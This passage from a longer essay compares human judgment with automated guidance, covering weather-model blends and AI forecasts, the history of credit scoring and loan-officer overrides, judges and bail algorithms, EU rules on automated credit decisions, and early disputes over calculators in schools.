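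The blend has some glaring faults. In one snowfall forecast, its single figure for total snow at 777 of 8,309 sites was so high that its own range of outcomes put the chance of more snow at under 1%. The figure and the range were calculated separately. Version 5.0, which went into operation on 5 May 2026, fixed this by deriving most single figures from the range, according to *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) from NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency.

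The new version also needed repairs. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-58* (2026) lists errors that the agency set out to correct on 18 June, including a bug in an index of severe storm risk. A more serious fix followed on 28 July. *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) describes anomalous temperature guidance, especially as the seasons changed and along the coasts and Great Lakes shores.

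Part of the cause is how the blend corrects temperatures. Software ranks a forecast among the model's recent forecasts and replaces it with the recent actual temperature of the same rank. In the first heatwave of the year, the forecast ranks near the top of a sample from late winter and spring, and there are few cases that high on which to base a correction. Manikin and Rudack show a case in which the correction made an already hot forecast hotter. The July fix gave less weight to older days, added the current forecast to the sample and simplified the correction at the extremes.

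A forecaster who knows the local lakeshore could well spot an absurd temperature there. That forecaster can change it in the first three days of the forecast, but on days 4 to 7 the correction depends on consultation with the national centre. A flaw in a national default also affects more areas than one forecaster's mistake, because it reaches every office at once. Greater average accuracy may well be worth this risk, but somebody still has to check the output.

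### AI models and what forecasters think of them

Physical models calculate the weather from equations. The newest AI weather models learn from past data how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, though they often still start from an analysis prepared by a physics-based system. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that NOAA put three AI-based global forecasting applications into operation on 17 December 2025. One of them, AIGFS, is a counterpart to the agency's main global model. According to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the older model's computing resources. It also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones several days ahead significantly better than the older model.

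Version 5.0 of the national blend includes both AIGFS and the European centre's AI model, so forecasters who start from the blend now rely partly on AI, whether or not they have formed an opinion of it.

Most forecasters seem willing to use AI. In *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023, and none opposed using AI. The researchers showed 12 of them a new product and only later told them it was AI. Nobody thought worse of it after learning this, and some became more enthusiastic. Several cared only about how well it performed. Opponents of AI may have declined to take part or kept quiet, and the interviews recorded attitudes rather than use.

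The forecasters' worries were mostly sensible. Some feared for their jobs. Others expected AI models to miss extreme events, because the training data contain so few, and expected colleagues to trust the models in conditions unlike those in the training data. One forecaster would rather trust a physical model on extremes than an AI model trained on one example for the county. Some of the optimism was less well founded. Several forecasters believed that AI guidance continually learns from its mistakes, but developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally.

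*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at 16 of these interviews. Forecasters came to trust guidance by using it repeatedly and learning where it failed. At least half considered it essential to know a product's failure modes and to be able to compare it with observations. One said that neither a colleague's recommendation nor a paper was enough, and that they believed in a model only after trying it several times. The same forecaster at first wanted to know what went into a model, but found this less important after coming to trust it.

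This is a good way to learn when to override a tool, if the tool stays the same for long enough. A forecaster with a favourite model told the researchers, "I know its weaknesses", and could adjust for them. The national blend is harder to learn this way because its weights for temperature can change with every run, and its developers revised it three times between May and July 2026.

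## Credit scores replace the loan officer's judgment, 1941 to today

Over about forty years, American lenders handed most of their routine decisions to statistical formulas. They did this even though lenders wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays, while weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right to follow the computer.

Before credit scores, lending depended on reputation. *The Narrative and the Algorithm* (Lipartito, 2011) describes how R. G. Dun, a credit-reporting agency that began in 1841, had local lawyers write accounts of shopkeepers for the New York wholesalers who supplied them. Consumer lenders worked similarly. Those who lent against household goods inspected the borrower's home to list the furniture and to judge the borrower's character. By the middle of the twentieth century, thousands of local credit bureaus kept files on debts, marriages,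 divorces and people who had left town without paying. A credit manager read the file, questioned the applicant and decided whether to grant credit. *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand, 1941) notes that some writers on credit summed up what to look for as three C's: character, capacity and capital.

David Durand, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, tested such ideas against lenders' records. His *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941) describes how he sorted a sample of past loans into "good" and "bad" and compared the two groups of borrowers. Banks took little interest. According to Rona-Tas's *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, the calculations were very slow without a computer, and most bankers found the mathematics hard to follow.

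In 1956 Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, started a consulting firm in California called Fair, Isaac & Company. They wrote to fifty of the largest American consumer lenders, offering to calculate the odds that an applicant would repay. Only one replied, a finance company called American Investment (Poon, *What Lenders See*, 2012). By 1958 Fair Isaac had installed its first two commercial scorecards, one for the St. Louis area and one for Louisiana. Much of the work was clerical. Analysts visited loan offices in shopping centres to photograph handwritten ledger cards, and women working from home coded the records for a computer to read.

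### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a table that gives points for each answer on a loan application. Fair Isaac built scorecards from closed accounts by comparing borrowers' answers when they applied with how their loans turned out. Someone first had to decide what counted as a bad loan. Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007) gives examples that range from one missed payment to three months without paying.

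Suppose a lender has 900 closed loans, 800 good and 100 bad. With no other information, the odds that a new borrower will repay are 8 to 1. The lender asks three questions, and its records show how good and bad borrowers answered them. The ratio in the table is the share of good borrowers who gave an answer divided by the share of bad borrowers who gave it.

| Answer | Good borrowers | Bad borrowers | Ratio | Points |
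|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | +10 |
| Rents | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | −8 |
| Two years or more in job | 80% | 40% | 2.00 | +10 |
| Less than two years in job | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | −16 |
| Has a bank account | 75% | 50% | 1.50 | +6 |
| No bank account | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | −10 |

Good borrowers are twice as likely as bad ones to own a home, so learning that an applicant owns one doubles the odds, from 8 to 1 to 16 to 1. Each further answer multiplies the odds again. But clerks had to work out scores by hand, and Poon reports that they could manage addition but had trouble with multiplication. Logarithms turn one into the other:

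points = 10 × log₂(ratio)

On this scale, every 10 points doubles the odds. Everyone starts with 30 points because the starting odds are 8 to 1, and reaching 8 takes three doublings. An answer that good and bad borrowers give equally often has a ratio of 1, so it earns no points.

The lender's rule is to refuse applicants who score below a cut-off. If a good loan earns $50 and a bad one loses $600, the lender needs at least 12 good loans for each bad one to break even, which puts the cut-off at about 36 points. A tenant with a long-held job and a bank account scores 30 − 8 + 10 + 6 = 38, or about 14 good loans for each bad one, and gets the loan. A homeowner with a new job and a bank account scores 30 + 10 − 16 + 6 = 30, or 8 to 1, and is refused.

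*The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004) explains that the older method was often a series of hurdles. A lender that refused all tenants would have turned the first applicant away, but on a scorecard, strengths can make up for a weakness. The second applicant would probably have repaid, since eight out of nine people with that score do. Lenders who use scores refuse many people who would have repaid, because their answers do not distinguish them from those who would not.

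Older people are more likely both to own a home and to have held a job for years. The example ignores this link, and giving full points for both answers would partly count the same fact twice. Fair Isaac used discriminant analysis, a statistical method that sets all the weights together to account for such overlap. Fishelson-Holstine, who was a vice-president at the company, argues that loan officers often counted such facts twice.

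Another problem is that the records cover only people the lender accepted, so the points may be wrong for the kind of person it used to refuse. This problem has no full solution. A lender could accept everyone for a while to see how those people repay, but this would be expensive, and Rona-Tas points out that it would also attract different applicants.

### What overcame the resistance

Fair Isaac sold its scorecards mainly on their accuracy. Fishelson-Holstine reports that the early scorecards cut delinquencies by up to 20–30% for the same volume of lending, or allowed 20–30% more lending at the same level of delinquency. These are the company's own figures, and there was little independent evidence. Rona-Tas found that a 1979 article often cited as proof that scores beat loan officers contains an admission that nobody had reported a proper comparison. Research in other fields gave more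 support to mechanical prediction. In a review of 136 studies comparing it with expert judgment, up to half favoured the mechanical method and at most one in seven favoured the experts, but only five of the studies concerned economic questions.

Fair Isaac had working scorecards in 1958, but most lenders did not adopt them until the 1970s, so accuracy does not explain the timing. A scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop, and each lender needed its own. Loan officers also had reason to resist a product that made their expertise less valuable. An industry witness told Congress in 1974 that formal methods would "freeze credit granting criteria into established molds".

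Credit cards made the old methods look expensive, because a card account is a small loan that rarely justifies hours of an officer's time. Skipping the checks could be expensive too. Lipartito describes how Bank of America had heavy losses after sending cards to some 60,000 Californians in the late 1950s without the usual background checks. Scoring gave banks a cheap way to screen large numbers of strangers.

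The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 added a legal reason to use credit scores. It barred lenders from considering an applicant's sex or marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. But some of the law's supporters disliked statistical lending. Representative Leonor Sullivan wanted lenders to judge individuals and ignore the loss records of groups, and the US Commission on Civil Rights said lenders should not use statistical findings to assess applicants.

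The law encouraged credit scoring. A lender accused of discrimination had to defend its decisions, and one with a scorecard could show that it had applied the same rule to everyone. The Federal Reserve's regulations also allowed lenders to use age in a system that was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as they did not mark elderly applicants down for their age. Lenders who relied on judgment had less freedom to consider age. In 1976 a bankers' trade magazine told readers who were not yet using point-scoring to start "fast, and well".

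By the end of the 1970s, according to Fishelson-Holstine, 60% of the largest US banks and 70% of finance companies used scoring for at least one type of credit. But Fair told a Senate hearing around that time that scores played a part in only 20% to 30% of decisions on credit applications. The Act probably sped up a change already under way, since lenders became more receptive to scoring in about 1972, according to Fair Isaac's own history.

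Small lenders still could not afford their own scorecards and often had too few past loans to build them. In 1989 Fair Isaac released a general score that used only the files of a national credit bureau. It became known as the FICO score, and by 1991 all three national bureaus offered a version. Poon describes how large lenders, already Fair Isaac's customers, pressed the bureaus to sell the score. Fair Isaac scaled the three versions so that a given number meant the same risk at each bureau. A lender could now buy a score for almost anyone with a credit file, including people who had never applied to that lender.

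Mortgage lenders were the last to adopt credit scores. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, recommended that lenders use FICO scores. Lenders who hoped to sell their loans had a strong reason to do so, and by 2004 Fair Isaac estimated that more than 75% of new US mortgages involved its score.

Cost seems to have mattered most in lenders' decisions to adopt credit scoring. The extra accuracy was available years earlier, and the 1974 Act applied to small lenders long before most of them used scores. Lenders could adopt scoring easily only once they could buy scores one at a time. Mortgages are a partial exception, because two buyers of mortgages were powerful enough to change lending practices across the whole market.

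### Borrowers never chose to defer

Loan applicants cannot disregard a credit score they distrust as they could a weather forecast. Lenders chose to use scores and their managers set the cut-offs, but loan officers had little more choice than applicants. Bank examiners treat frequent overrides of the cut-off as a warning sign of discrimination. The few studies of loans that officers made against the score suggest that most were mistakes.

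For decades, borrowers could not see their credit scores, so the near-universal use of scores is weak evidence that the public trusts them. California passed a disclosure law in 2000. Fair Isaac then set up a website that sold people their own scores, and advertised it during the Super Bowl in January 2003.

Many borrowers probably still benefited from scoring. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) concluded that over the previous 25 years credit had become easier to get, both for the population as a whole and for the main racial and ethnic groups, and that scoring had probably contributed. Scoring let lenders assess strangers cheaply and compete for customers far from their branches. The Board had little direct evidence of how much scoring had contributed, partly because it had been widespread for so long.

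### Lost context and the Lindsey case

In November 1995 a computer program led the Bank of New York to refuse a Toys R Us credit card to Lawrence Lindsey, a Federal Reserve governor who earned $123,100 a year. American Banker's *Lindsey Incident a Lesson in Credit Scoring* gives the reason as too many credit inquiries, which are lenders' requests to see a person's file. Many inquiries can mean that someone urgently needs money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Member Rejected for Credit Card* (1995), Lindsey took the refusal in good humour, remarking "At least they are turning somebody down for credit cards" while testifying to Congress about the aggressive marketing of cards.

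The first article called the episode a "crushing blow" to scoring and predicted that staff would now look into such cases before refusing credit. A reply, American Banker's *Managing Credit Risk Means Getting the Right Mix*, argued that the coverage showed how poorly some people in the industry understood credit decisions. It pointed out that many struggling workers never miss a payment, while some wealthy people leave many debts unpaid. This is fair, and a high salary is weaker evidence that someone will repay than it looks. But a loan officer who knew why Lindsey's file had so many inquiries would have had evidence that the formula lacked.

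Lenders who didn't use scores could overlook an applicant's circumstances just as easily. In 1974 a retired man in New Jersey complained that a bank had invited him and his wife to apply for a card and then rejected them. They had a pension of over $14,000 a year and $50,000 in securities, and they owned their home outright. He blamed a rule against retired people. A scorecard would at least have given the couple points for their other answers.

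### Errors in credit files

A credit score can be no more accurate than the credit report it is based on. In a 2012 study for Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission asked 1,001 people to review their reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their score, and 21% disputed an error and got a bureau to change a report. The score changed for 13%, and 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Most errors did little harm, but 5% of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be about ten million people.

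Fishelson-Holstine replies that scorecard designers avoid items that are often missing or unreliable and use related, more dependable ones instead. This reduces the average damage from bad data, but it does not help someone whose file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. Lenders also have little reason to check the file, because they lose little by refusing one good customer. The applicant loses much more but can only dispute the file, often after the refusal.

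### Unequal effects

Early scorecards could include race. A federal official told Congress in 1975 that one large lender's system had given seven points to white applicants, four to applicants of Spanish origin and none to Black applicants. The lender, Household Finance, replied that this had been a trial it had dropped in 1970. Poon identifies Fair Isaac as the system's developer. When a senator asked Fair whether lenders should be allowed to consider race, he said yes, because leaving out any factor that predicted repayment would make decisions less accurate. He argued that if Congress wanted to favour a group, it should openly set a target for approvals.

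Congress had already rejected that approach, but removing race from the formula did not make average scores equal across racial groups. For its 2007 report, the Federal Reserve Board linked the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic data from the Social Security Administration and found that Black and Hispanic people had lower average scores than white and Asian people. In every group, though, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on their debts.

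The Board also tested whether any items in credit files were only stand-ins for race. Its staff built a scoring model and then re-estimated it using people of only one race. An item that had worked only by revealing race should have lost its weight, but the scores hardly changed. The staff ran the same test for age and found that the length of a person's credit history was partly a stand-in for age, although it had predictive value of its own.

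Scores were more accurate for some groups than for others. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, apparently because their short credit histories resembled those of young people. Black borrowers fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same scores. The Board lacked data on wealth, employment and education, so it could not fully explain the differences.

These findings are good evidence against the claim that scores merely stand in for race, but they do not answer the objection that scores carry existing disadvantages into new lending decisions. Robert Sanderson, formerly of Fair Isaac, acknowledged to Poon that less privileged groups score lower and so are refused more often. Better prediction cannot settle whether lenders should offset this, because that is a question about fairness.

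### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Lenders now use scores to set interest rates and credit limits, decide who receives offers, and value bundles of loans for investors. Lenders have sometimes gone back to older methods. Lipartito describes a couple with excellent scores whose mortgage lender, around the time of the 2008 credit crisis, asked them for a "motivational letter" saying why they wanted the house and whether they planned to have children.

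Recent changes have mostly replaced one formula with another. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the two companies would accept VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the FICO score made by a company that the three national credit bureaus own. That November, Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans processed by its automated underwriting software, which assesses the borrower's risk itself. The European Union's Court of Justice, by contrast, ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

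PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has urged lenders to look beyond conventional credit histories when people with criminal records apply. Barr suggested using AI and cash-flow underwriting, which examines the money moving in and out of an applicant's accounts, to find people whose finances are now stronger than their credit files show.

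## What happened when lenders overrode the score, 1990s to 2026

Lenders override a credit score when they lend to an applicant who scores below the cut-off (a low-side override) or refuse one who scores above it (a high-side override).

Lenders can check the results only of low-side overrides, the loans they approve despite a low score, because they eventually find out whether those borrowers repay. An officer who wrongly refuses people with good scores can make the same mistake for years, since the lender has no repayment record to check.

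Even low-side overrides are easy to misjudge. Compliance Action (1999), a trade publication, advised lenders to check their bad debts for loans that an officer had approved despite a failing score. It said a disproportionate number of these would be "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)".

That test is too harsh. A fair one would compare the officers' loans with what the score predicted for the same applicants. Suppose again that a good loan earns $50 and a bad one loses $600, and that 4% of a lender's ordinary loans go bad. Officers make 100 loans to applicants whose scores imply that 11 will go bad, and only six do. These loans earn $1,100 (94 × $50 − 6 × $600), whereas loans to 100 typical applicants with the same scores would have lost $2,150. The officers chose well, but their loans still went bad 1.5 times as often as ordinary ones and will be overrepresented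 among the bad debts.

### How lenders came to ration overrides

By the late 1990s, American lenders had heard that bank examiners would look for discrimination if overrides exceeded 10% of decisions. Compliance Action said this was more or less true, at least of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. But it warned that the figure was "word on the street" and not in the written procedures. It told lenders to audit their overrides when they reached 5% of decisions or even less, and to look for branches or individual officers with unusual patterns.

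Examiners worried about overrides because officers could use them to favour some applicants over others, even when the formula was neutral. Of 100 white and 100 Black applicants who all scored just below the cut-off, for example, officers might approve 20 of the white applicants but only five of the Black ones. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) collects views on this problem from lenders, researchers and campaigners. One contributor, Dan Immergluck, cited Deposit Guaranty, a lender that had favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. He also noted that a lender could get around any quota by leaving the overriding to outside brokers and reporting almost none of its own.

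Kevin Stein, of the California Reinvestment Committee, wanted lenders to write clear rules for overrides, record the reason for each one in the file, and let only a few senior staff make them. He did not want fewer low-side overrides, and complained that second reviews of refused applicants often seemed "more theoretical than real" and merely confirmed the refusal. Fifth Third Bank told the Fed that a committee met weekly to review every mortgage it had refused to a minority applicant. The bank's refusal rate for Black applicants in its home market was 25% lower than the combined rate for lenders there. But the bank had also set ambitious lending targets there, so the reviews may not explain the lower rate.

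Michael LaCour-Little, of Wells Fargo, pointed out that officers override a score most often when it leaves out an important risk factor, so frequent overrides may mean that the score needs rebuilding. A lender that uses a quota to hold overrides below 5% could suppress the evidence that its scorecard is out of date.

### Whether anyone overrides a mortgage score

Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued in an article for the Boston Fed that "override" was the wrong word for mortgages. With credit cards, the score is often the only thing a lender considers, so lending below the cut-off reverses a decision. Mortgage software instead sorts applications into Yes, No and Maybe. Lenders approve nearly all of the Yes group, and usually review the small No group along with the many Maybes. An underwriter who approves a Maybe isn't overriding the software, because it made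 no decision on that application.

Longhofer gave the example of an applicant who missed payments because of a documented illness and has since recovered. Such cases are too rare and varied for a model to learn from. He thought banning discretion would hurt poorer applicants most, because they were more likely to be Maybes. Lenders would have to refuse all the Maybes, or accept more of them automatically and raise prices to cover the losses.

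The design of the software supports Longhofer's view. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs return either "Accept" or "Caution", and "Caution" means a person must look at the application (Khoei 2025, *When Models Fail*). But lenders may still treat a Maybe as a No. Longhofer acknowledged that a review takes effort, and that investors might not buy loans the model had "rejected". He also accepted that subjective reviews can hide illegal discrimination. That danger is no smaller when the decisions are called reviews instead of overrides, and a large Maybe group creates more opportunities for it.

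### What loan officers know that the formula does not

Early studies suggested that most loans officers made against the score were mistakes. Later research, with far more data, is kinder to them.

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) examined more than a million loan applications from customers of German savings banks. Loan officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers and people of medium credit quality. For customers with no credit history, they relied mainly on soft information, meaning knowledge and impressions that do not fit into a standard form. For the rest, they mostly reinterpreted hard information, such as how heavily a customer used a credit line.

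The loans that officers used their discretion to approve performed no differently from other loans. If the score had rated those borrowers as riskier, the officers had modest success, because those loans would have been expected to perform worse. The comparison doesn't cover the customers whom officers refused.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested discretion more directly, in an experiment with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell to them on credit. Its neural network recommends how much credit each customer should get. A randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers got a slider that let them move the recommended amount up or down. Suppliers could already depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Those with the slider increased their departures by 18% more than the others.

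Afterwards, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. But the difference came entirely from private companies that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, the slider had no detectable effect. Apparently the suppliers knew something useful about the obscure companies, while the network already captured most of what could be known about the rest. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

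*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender in Zhejiang, China, whose loan officers made the decisions until 2020. An AI system replaced them in 2021, and in mid-2023 the company brought loan officers back to review the AI's recommendations. A new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and competition was pushing the company towards small businesses, for which soft information mattered more. The AI now makes its recommendation using over 20,000 variables, and an officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

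Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI:

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit approved | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit per loan | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

On average, the officers raised profit on a loan by about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they lowered it on about 43% of loans. Much of the gain came from lending more. They approved 27% more credit and made 9% more profit, so they earned less per yuan of credit. The figures for the AI are also hypothetical, because nobody can observe how borrowers would have behaved under terms they were never offered. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's smaller, more expensive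 loans.

Officers added more value when their notes recorded soft information, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower had been in a lawsuit, and less when they asked for facts that the AI had already processed. One officer told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But on these figures, experience helped mainly when it led officers to information the AI lacked.

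An officer can also find grounds for an override in the algorithm's own reasoning. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's advice. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Evaluators were more likely to rightly disagree with the algorithm when it contradicted itself, as it would if it recommended refusal but listed mostly favourable facts.

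Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a small number of corrections, and disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons overrode it about as often as those who didn't, but chose their overrides better. They approved good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

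### When officers want the loan to go through

Officers may also override a score because approving the loan benefits them. A large car-lending experiment shows how much this can cost, although it compared people with a machine and did not test overrides. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (*Rise of the Machines*, 2021) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 while keeping its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to one or the other, which led to about 140,000 loans.

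Human-approved loans earned a profit of 26.4%. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, which made them 10.2% more profitable. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, and their borrowers were 6.8% less likely to default. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex.

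Part of the gap came from competition for customers. Car dealers send an application to several lenders, which bid for it. This lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose by approving a cluster of risky loans just below that limit, at lower rates than the machine charged. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

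People did worst on complex car loans but helped most with obscure business customers, probably because suppliers deal with their customers directly, while a car underwriter usually works from a file that a dealer has sent. For an underwriter without first-hand knowledge, a difficult case is just a harder calculation, and the machine is better at those.

The other lending studies found similar pressures. In the slider experiment, suppliers who were competing for a customer took on worse credit risks, but they also won more orders. That may have been a sensible trade, but the score could not reflect it because it predicts only late payment. The Chinese officers made less profitable decisions when they came from the same hometown as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at the busiest hours and around national holidays, when they were probably tired.

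In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting the quality of approved loans in its officers' evaluations. Afterwards, personal ties and approval targets did less harm and soft information did more good, but officers' aversion to the algorithm and their fatigue did more harm. Holding officers responsible for bad loans may make them more careful without making them more willing to accept good advice.

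### Judges who overrode bail algorithms

American judges face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges override these algorithms far more often than lenders would allow. In one experiment that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed the algorithm's recommendations only 70% of the time.

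*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether such overrides improve accuracy. As with high-side overrides in lending, some outcomes can't be observed, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date. The paper therefore used differences between judges who handled similar cases to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

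The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more relevant private information and to react less to dramatic details of a case. An average across all judges would have hidden their better results, and so would a quota that allowed every judge the same number of overrides. A court or lender with good enough records could let people override more freely if their past overrides had worked.

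Fair-lending officials had reason to fear that overrides would bring back bias. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) cites evidence that a risk tool widened racial disparities in initial bail decisions because judges were more likely to override its recommendations for Black defendants than for similar white ones. But risk tools may have helped overall. *Man and machine* also reports a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that linked the tools to small reductions in incarceration and reoffending.

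### When the past stops predicting the future

The COVID-19 pandemic made past borrowers a poor guide to new ones. Many people lost their jobs suddenly. Others had permission to postpone payments, so their credit scores could be higher than their finances justified.

Khoei compared new-car loans underwritten automatically with those underwritten by people, before and after the pandemic began. Lenders usually send different kinds of borrowers to each, so a simple comparison would mislead. But at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, the chance of automated underwriting jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers scoring 719 and 721 are nearly alike, so a difference in their default rates may reflect whether the underwriting was automated.

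Among 179,968 loans near these thresholds, automated and human underwriting performed about equally well before the pandemic. Khoei estimates that afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three. These estimates are too large to take literally, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The method magnifies any small difference in defaults, and any error in measuring it, more than tenfold, because crossing a threshold raised the chance of automated underwriting by only about 8 points with all the controls in place.

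The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by approving smaller and shorter loans. Loans from fully automated lenders also worsened relative to those from lenders that used both automation and human underwriters, mainly among borrowers with lower incomes and lower credit scores. In the earlier experiment, during calmer years, the machine had its largest advantage with this same kind of borrower.

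Lenders that used both scores and underwriters sent only slightly more applications to underwriters during the pandemic, because the underwriters had little spare time and hiring was slow. A lender that wants human judgment in an emergency has to keep paying underwriters in the years when the score does as well or better.

### When a score counts as a decision in European law

American regulators worried that lenders would override scores too often or unfairly, while European courts have considered the possibility that lenders hardly override them at all. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Companies may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person consents, and the person can usually ask for a human to step in.

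SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that this rule did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. It had declined to tell a woman who had been refused a loan how it weighed the information in her score, citing trade secrecy. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise a borrower might get no explanation, since the bureau would not count as having made the decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

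The ruling makes it legally relevant how often lenders override scores. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice did not say how many overrides would change the outcome. But a lender that often departs from scores after a proper review can better argue that people make its decisions, though an American examiner might treat the same record as a warning sign.

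A second ruling, on 27 February 2025, dealt with what borrowers can find out. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

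The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. When a lender assesses an applicant by automated means, the applicant can ask for an explanation, present their case and request a review by a person. Hearing the applicant's case could matter more than the review, since the Chinese officers added most when they learned information the AI did not have.

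The EU's AI Act also classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires that the people overseeing these systems can override the output and are aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Awareness alone may achieve little, since explaining automation bias to Skitka's students only partly reduced it.

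## Calculators in classrooms, 1972 to 2026

Children might get a calculator before they had learned any arithmetic, whereas loan officers had years of practice at judging applicants before they were given a score to follow. Critics feared that children who started this way would never learn enough arithmetic to notice a wrong answer.

At first, calculators were too expensive to be much of a problem in classrooms. Hewlett-Packard released the HP-35, an early pocket scientific calculator, in 1972. Frank Wang, later the president of a textbook company, recalls in NCTM's *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999) that his father, a professor earning $15,000 a year, paid $350 for one. His father made him learn arithmetic by drill and let him use the calculator only to check his homework. By the early 1980s a solar-powered calculator cost less than $10, and schools had to decide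 what to do about calculators.

### Teachers for and against

In April 1980, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American association, told schools in its *Agenda for Action* to "take full advantage of the power of calculators and computers at all grade levels". *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) notes that the council still considered computational skills necessary.

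Britain reached a similar official position two years later. *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (Foxman and Duffin, 1997) describes the 1982 Cockcroft report, by a committee of inquiry into mathematics teaching. The committee found that many teachers resisted calculators, even in secondary schools. It thought the research, mostly American, was strong evidence that calculators did not harm pupils' basic arithmetic, and it asked examination boards to let all pupils use them by 1985.

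American opponents protested at the council's 1986 meeting, where teachers carried signs reading "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained" (Education Week, 1986). John Saxon, who led them, published back-to-basics textbooks and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. The council still adopted a policy of using calculators at every level. Two years later it asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse the policy, which led to the longest debate of their annual meeting (Mathis, 1988, *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*).

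Saxon argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* that young children would treat the calculator as "a magic box" and resist the dull practice that gives people a sense of number. He accepted calculators in high school and perhaps in junior high, so the disagreement was mostly about age.

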